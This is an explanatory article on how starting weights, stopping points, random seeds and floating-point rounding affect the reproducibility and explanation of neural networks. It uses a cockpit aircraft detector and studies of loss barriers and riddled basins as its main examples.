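# How starting weights and stopping points affect the reproducibility and explanation of neural networks in safety-critical teams

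## Starting weights, stopping points and what it means to reproduce a result

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function useful. A computer program usually draws the first values, called the starting weights, at random. It then changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to known correct answers, until a person or a rule ends the process. The engineers keep the weights from one moment in training, called the stopping point. The task determines neither the starting weights nor the stopping point, and engineers often choose the stopping point out of habit or according to the computing time available.

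Starting weights and stopping points create problems for both reproducibility and explanation. If engineers retrain a network on the same data with the same code, but change the starting weights or the stopping point, the new network can make just as few errors but on different inputs. An explanation of how one trained network arrives at its outputs may also be false of the next one, and it is then unclear whether anyone learned anything about the task from it. Both problems matter most in safety-critical teams, where people and machines act together and an error can cause serious harm. A person in such a team acts on the output of one particular network and gets used to its strengths and errors.

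### A traffic detector in the cockpit

Aircraft detection illustrates both problems. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes a system that uses a camera on an aircraft's nose to look for other aircraft. Ordinary software cuts each 12-megapixel picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network takes the tiles and outputs a box around each suspected aircraft, a category such as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A tracking program, also ordinary software, joins detections from successive pictures into tracks and drops those that do not persist. The pilot sees the remaining tracks on a display.

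Existing collision-avoidance systems rely on the other aircraft carrying compatible equipment, while a camera can also detect a glider that carries none. Cima and colleagues consider a version that feeds an autonomous flight computer as well. In the running example, the system only advises the pilot, who looks, judges and steers.

Daedalean has developed a product of this kind, PilotEye. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, explains that the network does not change in operation: "Given the same input, it will always produce the same output." The variation arises when engineers train the network on the ground, and a retrained version reaches the cockpit as a software update during maintenance.

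### How training works

Write the network as $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is a picture tile and $w$ is the list of all the weights, often millions of them. For every training picture, people have recorded the right answer $y$. A loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number, which is small when the output is good. The gradient $\nabla_w \ell$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

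$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_w \, \ell\big(f_{w_t}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets their size. $B_t$ is a mini-batch, a small group of $b$ training examples used in place of the whole data set because computing the gradient over all the pictures at every step would take too much computation. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. With 50,000 pictures and mini-batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. The program normally shuffles the pictures before each epoch.

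A mini-batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that the variance of this noise falls as $1/b$, where $b$ is the mini-batch size, and that at a constant learning rate the weights keep fluctuating in a region around a minimum. If engineers stop a run (one complete training of a network) at step 40,000, they get different weights than they would at step 40,500, even if the loss curve looks flat in between.

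Engineers divide their labelled pictures into three sets. Training adjusts the weights using only the training set. Engineers use the error on the validation set, called the validation loss, to help choose settings such as the learning rate and to pick a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment of the run. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the chosen network will do on new pictures. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh give a common stopping rule, which is to save the weights whenever the validation score reaches a new best and halt after some number of checks without improvement, "say 20".

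### Why the starting weights are random

Zero, or any other constant, looks like the neutral place to start, and it fails. The smallest network that shows why has one input, two hidden neurons (the units between input and output) and one output:

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, u_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, u_2 x)$$

Neuron $j$ multiplies the input by its weight $u_j$, replaces a negative result by zero, and contributes to the output with weight $v_j$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, the gradients are

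$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_j} = (f(x)-y)\,\max(0,u_j x), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_j} = \begin{cases} (f(x)-y)\,v_j\,x & \text{if } u_j x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each neuron's gradients depend only on the error $f(x)-y$, the input and the neuron's own two weights. Both neurons share the error and the input, so if $u_1=u_2$ and $v_1=v_2$, they have the same gradients and take the same step. Their weights therefore stay equal throughout training, and the network effectively has only one neuron.

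For example, a network could be trained to output the absolute value of $x$ from two examples, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, both with the right answer 1. The table shows training from four sets of starting weights, all with $v_1=v_2=0.5$. Each run uses a learning rate of 0.1 and has both examples in every mini-batch.

| Starting $u_1, u_2$ | After one step | Final output at $x=-1$ | Final output at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
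| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.513, 0.513 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.519, −0.519 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | −0.519, 0.519 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.515, 0.315 | 0 | 1 |

The identical start never solves the task, because a single neuron of this type cannot respond on both sides of zero. The two starts with opposite signs do solve it, and they end as the same function with the neurons swapped. Swapping neurons within a layer, together with their weights, never changes the output. The start at 0.5 and 0.3 fails even though its neurons differ. Both respond only to positive inputs, so the example at $x=-1$ produces a gradient of zero and the output there stays wrong. Unequal starting weights are therefore necessary but not sufficient. A wide layer will almost always contain some neurons that respond to positive inputs and some that respond to negative ones, so this failure is unlikely in practice, though runs can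 still differ in subtler ways.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* checks the same effect on a layer of 16 neurons. The largest difference between two neurons' gradients was 0.00 with constant starting weights and 0.16 with random ones. The problem still affects people who start from a trained network. *SPARKLING* (2026) shows that when engineers widen a network partway through training by copying neurons, each copy receives the same updates as its original and stays identical to it unless something makes them differ.

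Random values also need the right spread. The same textbook chapter describes networks with ten hidden layers trained to sort pictures of clothing into ten kinds. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. With a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, accuracy was between 85% and 87%. This rule sets the distribution but not the individual values, so an engineer who trains a network gets one of the many that the distribution can produce. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) therefore studies the whole population of these networks, called an ensemble.

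### What a specification leaves open

Even if a document specifies the detector's data, its architecture (the number and arrangement of its neurons) and its loss, many different networks can fit that description. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes the sources of variation. The starting weights depend on the seed, the number that fixes a program's pseudo-random choices. The seed usually also affects the division of the data into sets, the order in which pictures enter the mini-batches, and dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each step.

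Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Software for graphics processors can choose among several methods for the same operation, and NVIDIA, as quoted by Raschka, does not guarantee bit-for-bit agreement between generations of its processors. These tiny differences can grow. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) reports an experiment in which a network's neurons started out identical, so that only hardware noise could separate them. Training worked in some runs, but in several others the neurons drew apart too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 epochs.

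Training "until the loss stops falling" could also end at many different checkpoints, because the loss is noisy and someone has to decide how long it must go without falling before training stops.

### Four things called reproducibility

When engineers train the detector twice, in runs A and B, they can ask whether B reproduced A. The strictest standard, bitwise reproducibility, requires both runs to produce exactly the same weights.

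Functional reproducibility requires only that the two networks give the same outputs, whatever their weights. The toy networks with swapped neurons meet this standard but not the bitwise one. Equal weights guarantee equal outputs only if the arithmetic is also the same, which is one reason Cima and colleagues examine at length what can change when a network moves from the training computers to the aircraft. Engineers can't test every possible picture, so they compare outputs on a sample, which may not include the glider in front of a low sun. Small differences matter most near a boundary between categories. One of Cima and colleagues' illustrative outputs has a confidence of 0.45 for both "fixed-wing" and "rotorcraft", so a change in the third decimal place would decide the category.

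Requiring the same test score is a much weaker demand. Suppose two networks each judge whether 1,000 test tiles contain an aircraft, and each gets 50 wrong, for a score of 95%. Their churn, the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different predictions, can still range from 0%, if they get the same 50 tiles wrong, to 10%, if their errors don't overlap and they disagree on 100 tiles.

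Scientists mostly care whether repeated runs support the same conclusion, for instance that a new architecture finds small aircraft better than an old one. Runs that score 94.6% and 95.3% both support it if the old design reached 90%. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following the original documentation. It grades reproducibility by whether the investigators get the same outcome (in image classification, the labels that the network assigns to the test pictures), the same analysis (such as error rates), or only the same interpretation. It has no separate grade for getting the same weights.

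Other vocabularies draw different distinctions. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, speaks of repeatability when the same team uses the same set-up, reproducibility when a different team uses the same set-up, and replicability when both team and set-up differ. These terms describe who repeats the work and how. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) points out that what comes out the same is a separate question. Machine learning researchers use the terms even more loosely. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers that described themselves with one of the three words and found that they covered eight different topics. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with how to choose between competing models.

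Gundersen's emphasis on the conclusion is sensible for science. He sees little if any value in running identical code on identical hardware, since it only means that "someone else pushes a button". In a cockpit, though, the particular network matters, because the aircraft carries one set of weights. If a pilot has learned from experience that network A is late to pick up gliders against cloud, it doesn't help that network B has the same test score. After an incident, an investigator may want to rerun the identical code on identical hardware to confirm that the recorded data and code produced the network on board.

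### Two objects of explanation

When the detector reports a glider, a request for an explanation can be about the network or about the sky.

An explanation of the network describes how this set of weights turned this picture into a confidence of, say, 0.8. It may be a feature attribution, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Engineers can check it by altering those pixels and running the network again. An explanation of the task describes why "glider" is the right answer, for example because the aircraft has long thin wings and no propeller. Its truth doesn't depend on any network, and engineers can check it by looking at gliders.

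An explanation can be correct about a network but misleading about the task. Glider pilots look for rising air under cumulus clouds, so a set of training pictures might show most of its gliders near such clouds. Suppose network A, trained on those pictures, owes much of its confidence to the cloud, and network B owes more to the wings. An attribution that highlights the cloud is then correct for A but misleading about gliders. The attributions for A and B describe different functions, so they conflict only when someone reads both as accounts of what makes an object a glider. For the same reason, an explanation that changes after retraining may be an accurate report that the network has changed. An explanation that survives retraining can still be wrong about the task, because every run on those pictures could produce a network that relies on the clouds.

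Cima and colleagues name two main uses for explanations: to strengthen the assurance that data and training have produced what the developers intended, and to support the crew during operation. A developer who wants to know whether the installed network depends on clouds needs an explanation of that network, and a new one after each retraining. A pilot who sees an alert on the display more urgently needs to know whether there is a glider out there. The system that Cima and colleagues describe can show a thumbnail of the camera picture next to the track. The thumbnail contains no information about the weights, but it helps the pilot find the other aircraft by eye.

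## How small differences in the starting weights lead to different trained networks

The two-neuron network trained to compute the absolute value of $x$ succeeded or failed depending on its starting weights, but the four sets it started from were far apart. In larger networks, two runs can produce different trained networks even when their starting weights differ only in the last digit of one weight.

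### Early maps of the starting weights

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient of a network's loss, but researchers in the 1980s used the word for the whole training procedure. David Rumelhart and colleagues, who popularised it in 1986, reported that training rarely got stuck at a solution much worse than the best one. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack examined how this result depended on the starting weights. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which has nine adjustable numbers, on exclusive-or, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

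They first drew the starting weights at random from a range between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ and counted the runs that had not learned the function after 50,000 epochs. Failures were rare when $\rho$ was 0.5 or less, the usual choice at the time. When $\rho$ was between 2 and 4, the failure rate varied from 5% to 50%.

To see which starts failed, Kolen and Pollack held seven of the nine numbers fixed and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, giving 40,000 starts per grid. They trained the network from each start for up to 200 epochs and shaded each point by how long it took to learn. Many of the pictures have ragged, swirling boundaries, with fast starts right beside starts that failed. Similar patterns appeared when they kept the starting weights fixed and varied the learning rate and the momentum, which is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next.

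Kolen and Pollack also trained the network on a simpler function, "or", and made a map that coloured each start by the solution it led to. They counted two trained networks as the same solution if each of the nine weights had the same sign in both. This allows 512 solutions, of which they found 37. Areas that looked uniform on the map of training times contained several solutions on this map. They enlarged one swirl repeatedly, until neighbouring starts were 0.000016 apart, and still found intricate boundaries. They compared these to fractals, shapes that show new detail at every magnification.

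These maps show the networks' weights, not their answers. "Or" has only four possible inputs, so all the networks that learned it give the same four answers, whatever the signs of their weights. Kolen and Pollack thought that the sensitivity to starting weights meant "nothing at all" for engineering, because anyone who finds a good set of weights can copy it. They were more worried about science, and wanted researchers to publish their exact starting weights or file them in a public database. Copying lets engineers put the same detector in a hundred aircraft, but it doesn't help when they have to retrain the detector with new pictures of gliders.

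### Why training has many destinations

A loss function is convex, like a bowl, if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. On a convex loss, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate moves toward the lowest loss from any starting weights. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so it can have many separate low regions, some lower than others.

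*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes "student" networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The teacher supplies the right answers, so a perfect solution exists. Depending on their starting weights, the students reached either the global minimum, which is the lowest loss possible, or one of two kinds of local minimum, where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby but not the lowest overall. The similarity between student and teacher at the start predicted better than chance which students would reach the global minimum, but it was hardly better than chance at predicting which would end in one particular kind of local minimum.

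Even a perfect solution has many equivalent versions, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, so a layer of only 16 has about 21 trillion. Networks that use the tanh function have a further symmetry. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh neuron also leaves the output unchanged.

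A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training leads to the same trained network. The word "basin" comes from geography, where rain that falls in a river's basin drains into that river. Raindrops that land a centimetre apart on either side of a watershed can end up in different seas, and starting weights that differ only slightly can likewise lead to different trained networks if they lie in different basins.

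Researchers often judge whether two trained networks lie in the same low region by the loss barrier between them. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two sets of weights and $L(w)$ is the average loss over the training data, the barrier is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha w_A + (1-\alpha) w_B\big) - \alpha L(w_A) - (1-\alpha) L(w_B) \Big].$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the first term gives the loss along the straight line from $B$ to $A$. The other two terms subtract the value found by interpolating between the losses at the two ends. The barrier is always zero when the loss is convex.

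The two successful runs of the absolute-value network end with $u = (1, -1)$ and $u = (-1, 1)$, both with $v = (1, 1)$ and a loss of zero. On the line between them, $u = (2\alpha - 1,\; 1 - 2\alpha)$, so the output at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ is $|2\alpha - 1|$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - |2\alpha - 1|)^2$. At the midpoint both neurons have an incoming weight of zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The formula therefore gives a barrier of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, although the two networks compute the same function. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the two sets of weights identical and removes the barrier. A barrier between two real networks could likewise come only from a different order of neurons, so researchers have to rule that out before they conclude that the networks behave differently.

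### Changing one weight in an otherwise identical run

Ordinary retraining changes the starting weights, the order of the data and the rounding errors all at once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single small change. Earlier experiments had copied a half-trained network and trained the copies with different random noise from then on. Kwok and colleagues kept the noise the same for both copies:

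1. They choose starting weights, either random or from a network that someone has already trained.
2. They train the network up to step $t$.
3. They copy it and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
4. They train both copies to the end with the same mini-batches in the same order, the same random alterations to the pictures, and arithmetic that gives the same result every time.
5. They measure how far apart the two trained networks are.

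Without the perturbation, the two copies finished with exactly the same weights. Any difference at the end of a real experiment therefore comes from the perturbation and how training changed it.

They expressed the size of the perturbation relative to the size of the network's weights at random initialisation. They set its direction using either random noise or the gradient from one extra mini-batch, which imitates a single stray training step. Most experiments trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A run took 25,000 steps and ended with a test accuracy of about 89%.

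Kwok and colleagues found that perturbing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training produced a large loss barrier between the trained networks. They then applied changes of the same relative size to fewer and fewer weights, and changing just one was still enough to produce such a barrier. That change was well below the noise that graphics hardware introduces by itself, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to repeat a run by fixing the seed.

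The sensitivity falls quickly as training proceeds. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, after 125 steps, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the starting scale, still caused a barrier. If the detector's engineers restart from a checkpoint saved early in a run, the new run is therefore much more likely to end in the same low region than one that repeats the opening steps with a small error.

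Kwok and colleagues tested whether the perturbed copy had simply ended up with its neurons in a different order. They used a program that searches for the ordering that brings one network's weights as close as possible to the other's, but reordering did not lower the barriers. The program doesn't always find the best ordering, so it may have missed one that would lower them, but the same kind of program does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. They also compared the activity in the last hidden part of the two networks, using a measure that ignores the order of neurons, and found larger differences after earlier and larger perturbations. They concluded that the copies had learned different functions.

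That conclusion is reasonable, but the barrier is indirect evidence for it. In the absolute-value example, the networks compute the same function despite the barrier between them. Two networks can also disagree on individual pictures when there is no barrier. Kwok and colleagues found some difference in internal activity even between networks with a barrier of zero.

Some training settings reduced the sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider network with fewer layers was more stable than the standard one. Lengthening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, from 2% to 20% of the run also improved stability. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but perturbations at the very start still caused barriers. The evidence on two other settings is hard to use because the main text and an appendix contradict each other. According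 to the main text, larger mini-batches increase stability and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduces it, but the appendix reports the reverse for both.

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the exact starting values matter less than the strategy for choosing them, meaning the probability distribution and its spread. In earlier experiments they cite, two distributions of the same type that differed only in a parameter led to test errors up to 12% apart, or training worked with one and failed with the other. This fits the finding that networks could not sort pictures of clothing when their starting weights had too small a spread.

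The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a different outcome. Stein and Raidl judge outcomes by whether training converges and how large the error is. By that standard, changing a single weight barely matters, since all the ResNet-20 networks had about the same accuracy. But it matters a great deal to a pilot who knows which gliders the present detector is slow to find. In discussing explanation, Stein and Raidl also point out that a weather forecaster has only an approximate model of the atmosphere, whereas the training program is a complete and exact description of how the weights change. Yet for both kinds of sensitivity, researchers who can read every line of the program can rarely foresee what a choice of starting weights will do without running it.

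### Networks that start from earlier training

Engineers often take a network already trained on another task and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. The new run then starts from the pre-trained weights, and small differences in these change the final network much less than small differences in random starting weights do.

Kwok and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started fine-tuning from a late checkpoint and perturbed the weights by up to 1%, the barrier between the perturbed and unperturbed copies was zero to two decimal places. The copies stayed in the same low region but ended with clearly different weights. Their final distance in weight space was 39.4 after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 after one of 1%. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint taken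 at 0.24% of pre-training behaved much more like training from random weights.

More pre-training did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematical word problems.

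The same pattern may also hold for image models. After fine-tuning, a version of a vision model that had an additional round of training on labelled photographs had barriers about ten times as large as a version without it. This is weaker evidence than the BERT comparison, because the two versions differed in training data as well as training length. Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pre-training fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

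### Riddled basins

An engineer who learns that 0.01% is too large an error might try to match the starting weights to within 0.0001%. How much this helps depends on the shape of the basins. If a smooth line separates two basins, only starting weights close to the line are uncertain, and halving the error halves the width of the uncertain strip.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose that the basins in neural network training can have a much less helpful shape. They measure it with the uncertainty fraction $f(\varepsilon)$, the probability that two starts within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other lead to different destinations. For small $\varepsilon$ it often follows a power law,

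$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the uncertainty exponent. A smooth boundary has $\phi = 1$, an ordinary fractal boundary has an exponent between 0 and 1, and the closer $\phi$ is to 0, the less the engineer gains from precision.

A basin is riddled if every start in it, however small a neighbourhood one draws around it, has a positive volume of starts nearby that lead somewhere else. It has holes everywhere, and no part of it is solid. Mathematicians knew of such basins in other systems long before. Ly and Gong looked for them in a network small enough to analyse:

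$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[v_1 \tanh\big(\sqrt{2}\,u_1 x\big) + v_2 \tanh\big(\sqrt{2}\,u_2 x\big)\Big].$$

A network with two hidden neurons and four weights was trained on eight data points. Every training step used all eight points, so the starting weights alone determined the outcome. With a learning rate of 2.7, a run could end in three ways: the two neurons could become identical, they could become mirror images with opposite signs, or the weights could grow without limit.

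As in the absolute-value example, identical neurons stay identical. Within the set of networks that have them, the weights keep moving chaotically, and Ly and Gong calculated that two nearby sets of weights separate by a factor of about 1.13 per step. Networks just outside the set move towards it on average, at about 2% per step, but this rate fluctuates widely. When Ly and Gong divided a long run into stretches of 32 steps, nearby networks moved away from the set in 28.9% of the stretches.

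This push makes the holes. A run whose neurons are becoming more alike may reach a place where their difference grows again, and if the push lasts, the run escapes to one of the other two destinations. The chaotic motion repeatedly brings runs back near such places, and tiny differences determine whether they escape. The starts that lead to escape are therefore scattered among those that don't, at every scale. Maps of the destinations, made with over a million starts each, show a butterfly-like pattern that stays intricate as the magnification increases.

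Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks at each value of $\varepsilon$ and found $\phi \approx 0.08$. To halve the uncertainty, an engineer must reduce the error in the starting weights from $\varepsilon$ to some smaller $\varepsilon'$ with

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon}\right)^{0.08} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'} = 2^{1/0.08} = 2^{12.5} \approx 5{,}800.$$

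With a smooth boundary, cutting the error by a factor of 5,800 would cut the uncertainty by the same factor. In this model, even going from one correct decimal place to sixteen would cut the engineer's uncertainty only by a factor of about 16.

The two-neuron model gives less reason to worry about unpredictable decisions than about unpredictable weights. Reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's input and output weights doesn't change the network's output, so every network with mirror-image neurons has a counterpart with identical neurons that computes the same function. Much of the unpredictability in the model is in which of these two kinds of network training produces, and both kinds can compute the same set of functions. Only the third destination, where the weights grow without limit, is certainly a different outcome, and an engineer would notice it and discard the run.

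### How riddling differs from chaos

Chaos also makes small differences grow. Stein and Raidl illustrate this sensitive dependence with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next: $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. Starting from 0.51 gives a tenth value of 0.53049, while starting from 0.52 gives 0.99577, so a rough measurement of the first value isn't enough to predict the tenth. But almost all starting values lead to sequences that spread over the range from 0 to 1 in the same proportions, so the long-run behaviour is easy to predict.

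Riddling requires at least two possible long-run destinations and makes it hard to predict which one a run will reach. An ordinary fractal boundary can cause the same difficulty, but only for starts near the boundary, since most starts are surrounded by others that reach the same destination. In a riddled basin, every start has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different destination. In the two-neuron model, chaos keeps the weights moving while the neurons are identical, and riddling makes it uncertain whether they will become identical at all.

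### Signs of riddling in deep networks

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 networks of several types, including image networks and BERT. Their main example is a 12-layer network with 12,036 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They gave half the training pictures wrong labels, which made the task harder and shortened the experiments. The networks still classified about 97.6% of the test digits correctly.

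During these runs, the weights of some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank practically to zero. Ly and Gong defined a run's destination as the set of neurons that vanished in this way. On a grid of 255 by 255 starts, they found 1,772 destinations, thoroughly mixed together. They then trained networks from starts at smaller and smaller distances around a point in a mixed area. The exponent was $0.000 \pm 0.002$ over ten orders of magnitude of distance. The result was the same on ordinary processors, where the arithmetic repeats exactly, so accumulated hardware noise cannot be the reason.

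They also changed starting weights by the smallest amount a computer can represent, flipping the least significant bit (the last binary digit of a stored number). This was enough to make different neurons vanish in nearly half the pairs, an uncertainty fraction of 0.477. Test accuracy also varied about as much after a flipped bit as after a new set of random starting weights.

If one network has lost its third neuron and another its fifth, the two may be reordered versions of each other, so 0.477 is not the share of decisions that change. Ly and Gong therefore also measured churn, which is how often the two networks' predictions differ. Churn levelled off at about 2.9%, however close together the starting weights were, which would be 290 digits in a test set of 10,000. Two networks that each get 2.4% wrong can disagree on at most 4.8%, so the networks in a pair made many of their errors on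 different digits. Thirty-two measures of how similar two networks are, including churn, gave consistent results.

When Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, churn averaged 27%. Because there are only two possible answers, one network is wrong whenever two disagree, so the networks' average error on those reviews must have been at least 13.5%. Kwok and colleagues' BERT networks were 92% accurate on a different collection of positive and negative texts. Either Ly and Gong's networks were mediocre throughout or some runs went badly wrong, so 27% is a poor guide to how much two good language models would disagree.

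### Whether deep networks really have riddled basins

Ly and Gong showed that their two-neuron model meets the known conditions for riddling, though they inferred one of them, the presence of repelling points, from fluctuations in the pull. Deep networks have too many weights for the same analysis, so the evidence there consists of signs that riddling would produce. In the revised version of their paper, they call riddling a "candidate organizing principle", which seems about right.

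A simpler possible explanation for a flat curve is that small differences grow exponentially during training. A difference of one part in ten billion and a difference of one part in a thousand may then both reach full size long before the run ends. If so, the distance between the starts would hardly matter over the range that Ly and Gong measured, whether or not the basins have holes at every scale. Kwok and colleagues' results are some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because the distance between their ResNet-20 copies did not grow exponentially. But they used a different network and different training settings, so the question remains open for the digit networks.

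An exponent of zero, meaning a truly flat curve, can hold only over a limited range of distances. Lebesgue's density theorem, a general result about volumes, implies that around almost every start in a basin, riddled or not, the share of starts leading elsewhere tends to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. The law with $\phi = 0.08$ has this property, since $\varepsilon^{0.08}$ goes to zero, though extremely slowly. Ly and Gong's claim that no increase in precision helps is therefore too strong as a statement about mathematics, but it holds up well for computers, because the curve was still flat at the last binary digit.

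Ly and Gong's main measurement used starting weights around a reference point close to one of the destinations, where an ordinary random start would be unlikely to fall. But they report that the signatures remained when they tried other reference points, longer training and other thresholds for counting a neuron as vanished.

Their picture and the quick loss of sensitivity in the spawn-and-perturb experiment could both be true of the same network, because the two studies measured different things. They seem to conflict, since holes close to a destination would keep a run sensitive until the end. But Kwok and colleagues found no loss barrier between their networks after late perturbations, and networks without a barrier can still disagree on individual inputs. If both results hold for the same network, an early checkpoint would determine the general region where a run ends but not every decision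 of the final network.

Whether or not riddling is the right explanation, Kolen and Pollack's database of starting weights would have to store every digit, and its users would have to repeat the arithmetic exactly. Starting weights rounded to six decimal places might be little better than a new random draw for reproducing a trained network.

### The effect of the learning rate

Ly and Gong found that this sensitivity depends strongly on the learning rate. In the two-neuron model, the basins are not riddled at a rate of 0.1, partly riddled at 1, and fully riddled at 2.7. Deep networks were also less sensitive at lower rates. When the rate was 0.001 instead of 0.1, the digit networks trained from nearby starting weights ended up with nearly the same weights and predictions.

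*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montufar, 2026) reports a related result from a mathematical analysis of matrix factorisation, a simpler problem in which the goal is to find matrices whose product matches a given matrix. Near the largest learning rate at which training still converges, gradient descent becomes chaotic and its outcome unpredictable. If the loss includes regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, the boundary between starting points from which training converges and those from which it diverges is a fractal. This supports the link between large learning rates and sensitivity to the starting weights, though a fractal boundary is a weaker property than a riddled basin.

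In most of the set-ups that Ly and Gong tried, the learning rates low enough to make training reproducible also made performance worse, and the best-performing rate often lay in the sensitive range. A low rate can also make two networks agree by limiting how much they learn. With BERT, churn fell from 27% to 0.1% when Ly and Gong reduced the rate from 0.00005 to 0.0000001. But these runs began close to a network that they had already fine-tuned, and steps 500 times smaller probably left both copies near that network, so the copies agreed largely because neither had learned much that was new.

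The trade-off between performance and reproducibility isn't universal. When Ly and Gong trained the digit network with only correct labels, churn was about 3.5% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.4% at 0.001, and they found no such trade-off. The detector's engineers would have to measure both performance and reproducibility at several learning rates to find out whether their network has it.

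## What fixing the random seed does and does not achieve

The simplest response to this sensitivity is to fix the seed and record it. An engineer who always trains the detector with seed 1001 would then draw the same starting weights every time. This can produce the same network, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, where the unperturbed copies finished with identical weights. But those experiments also needed arithmetic that repeats exactly, which a fixed seed doesn't provide.

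### What a seed determines

A fixed procedure called a generator turns the seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. These numbers determine the starting weights, the order of the pictures and dropout, and often also random alterations such as flipping or cropping a picture. A training program may use several generators, and if an engineer forgets to seed one, part of the run remains random.

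The same seed gives the same sequence only if the generator is also the same. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple graphics processor produce three different sequences from one seed. They avoided the problem by computing the $i$-th random number directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on the chip. Software libraries differ too. Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, cite a team that failed to reproduce a network's performance in a second library despite using the same seed and data.

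### Why the same sum can give different results

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Pete Warden (2022), in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, gives an example with three numbers:

$$(0.00000005 + 0.00000005) + 1 = 1.00000012, \qquad 0.00000005 + (0.00000005 + 1) = 1.$$

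In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If the computer adds 0.00000005 to 1, the result is closer to 1, so it rounds down to 1. The same happens if the computer then adds a second number of that size. But if it adds the two small numbers together first, their sum is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so adding that sum to 1 gives a result that rounds up.

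Each entry in a gradient is a sum of many terms. A graphics processor splits this sum among many small units and often combines the partial results as they arrive. Warden, who worked on the software library TensorFlow, explains that the time each unit takes depends on outside events, such as interruptions from other programs. The order of addition can therefore change between runs on the same machine.

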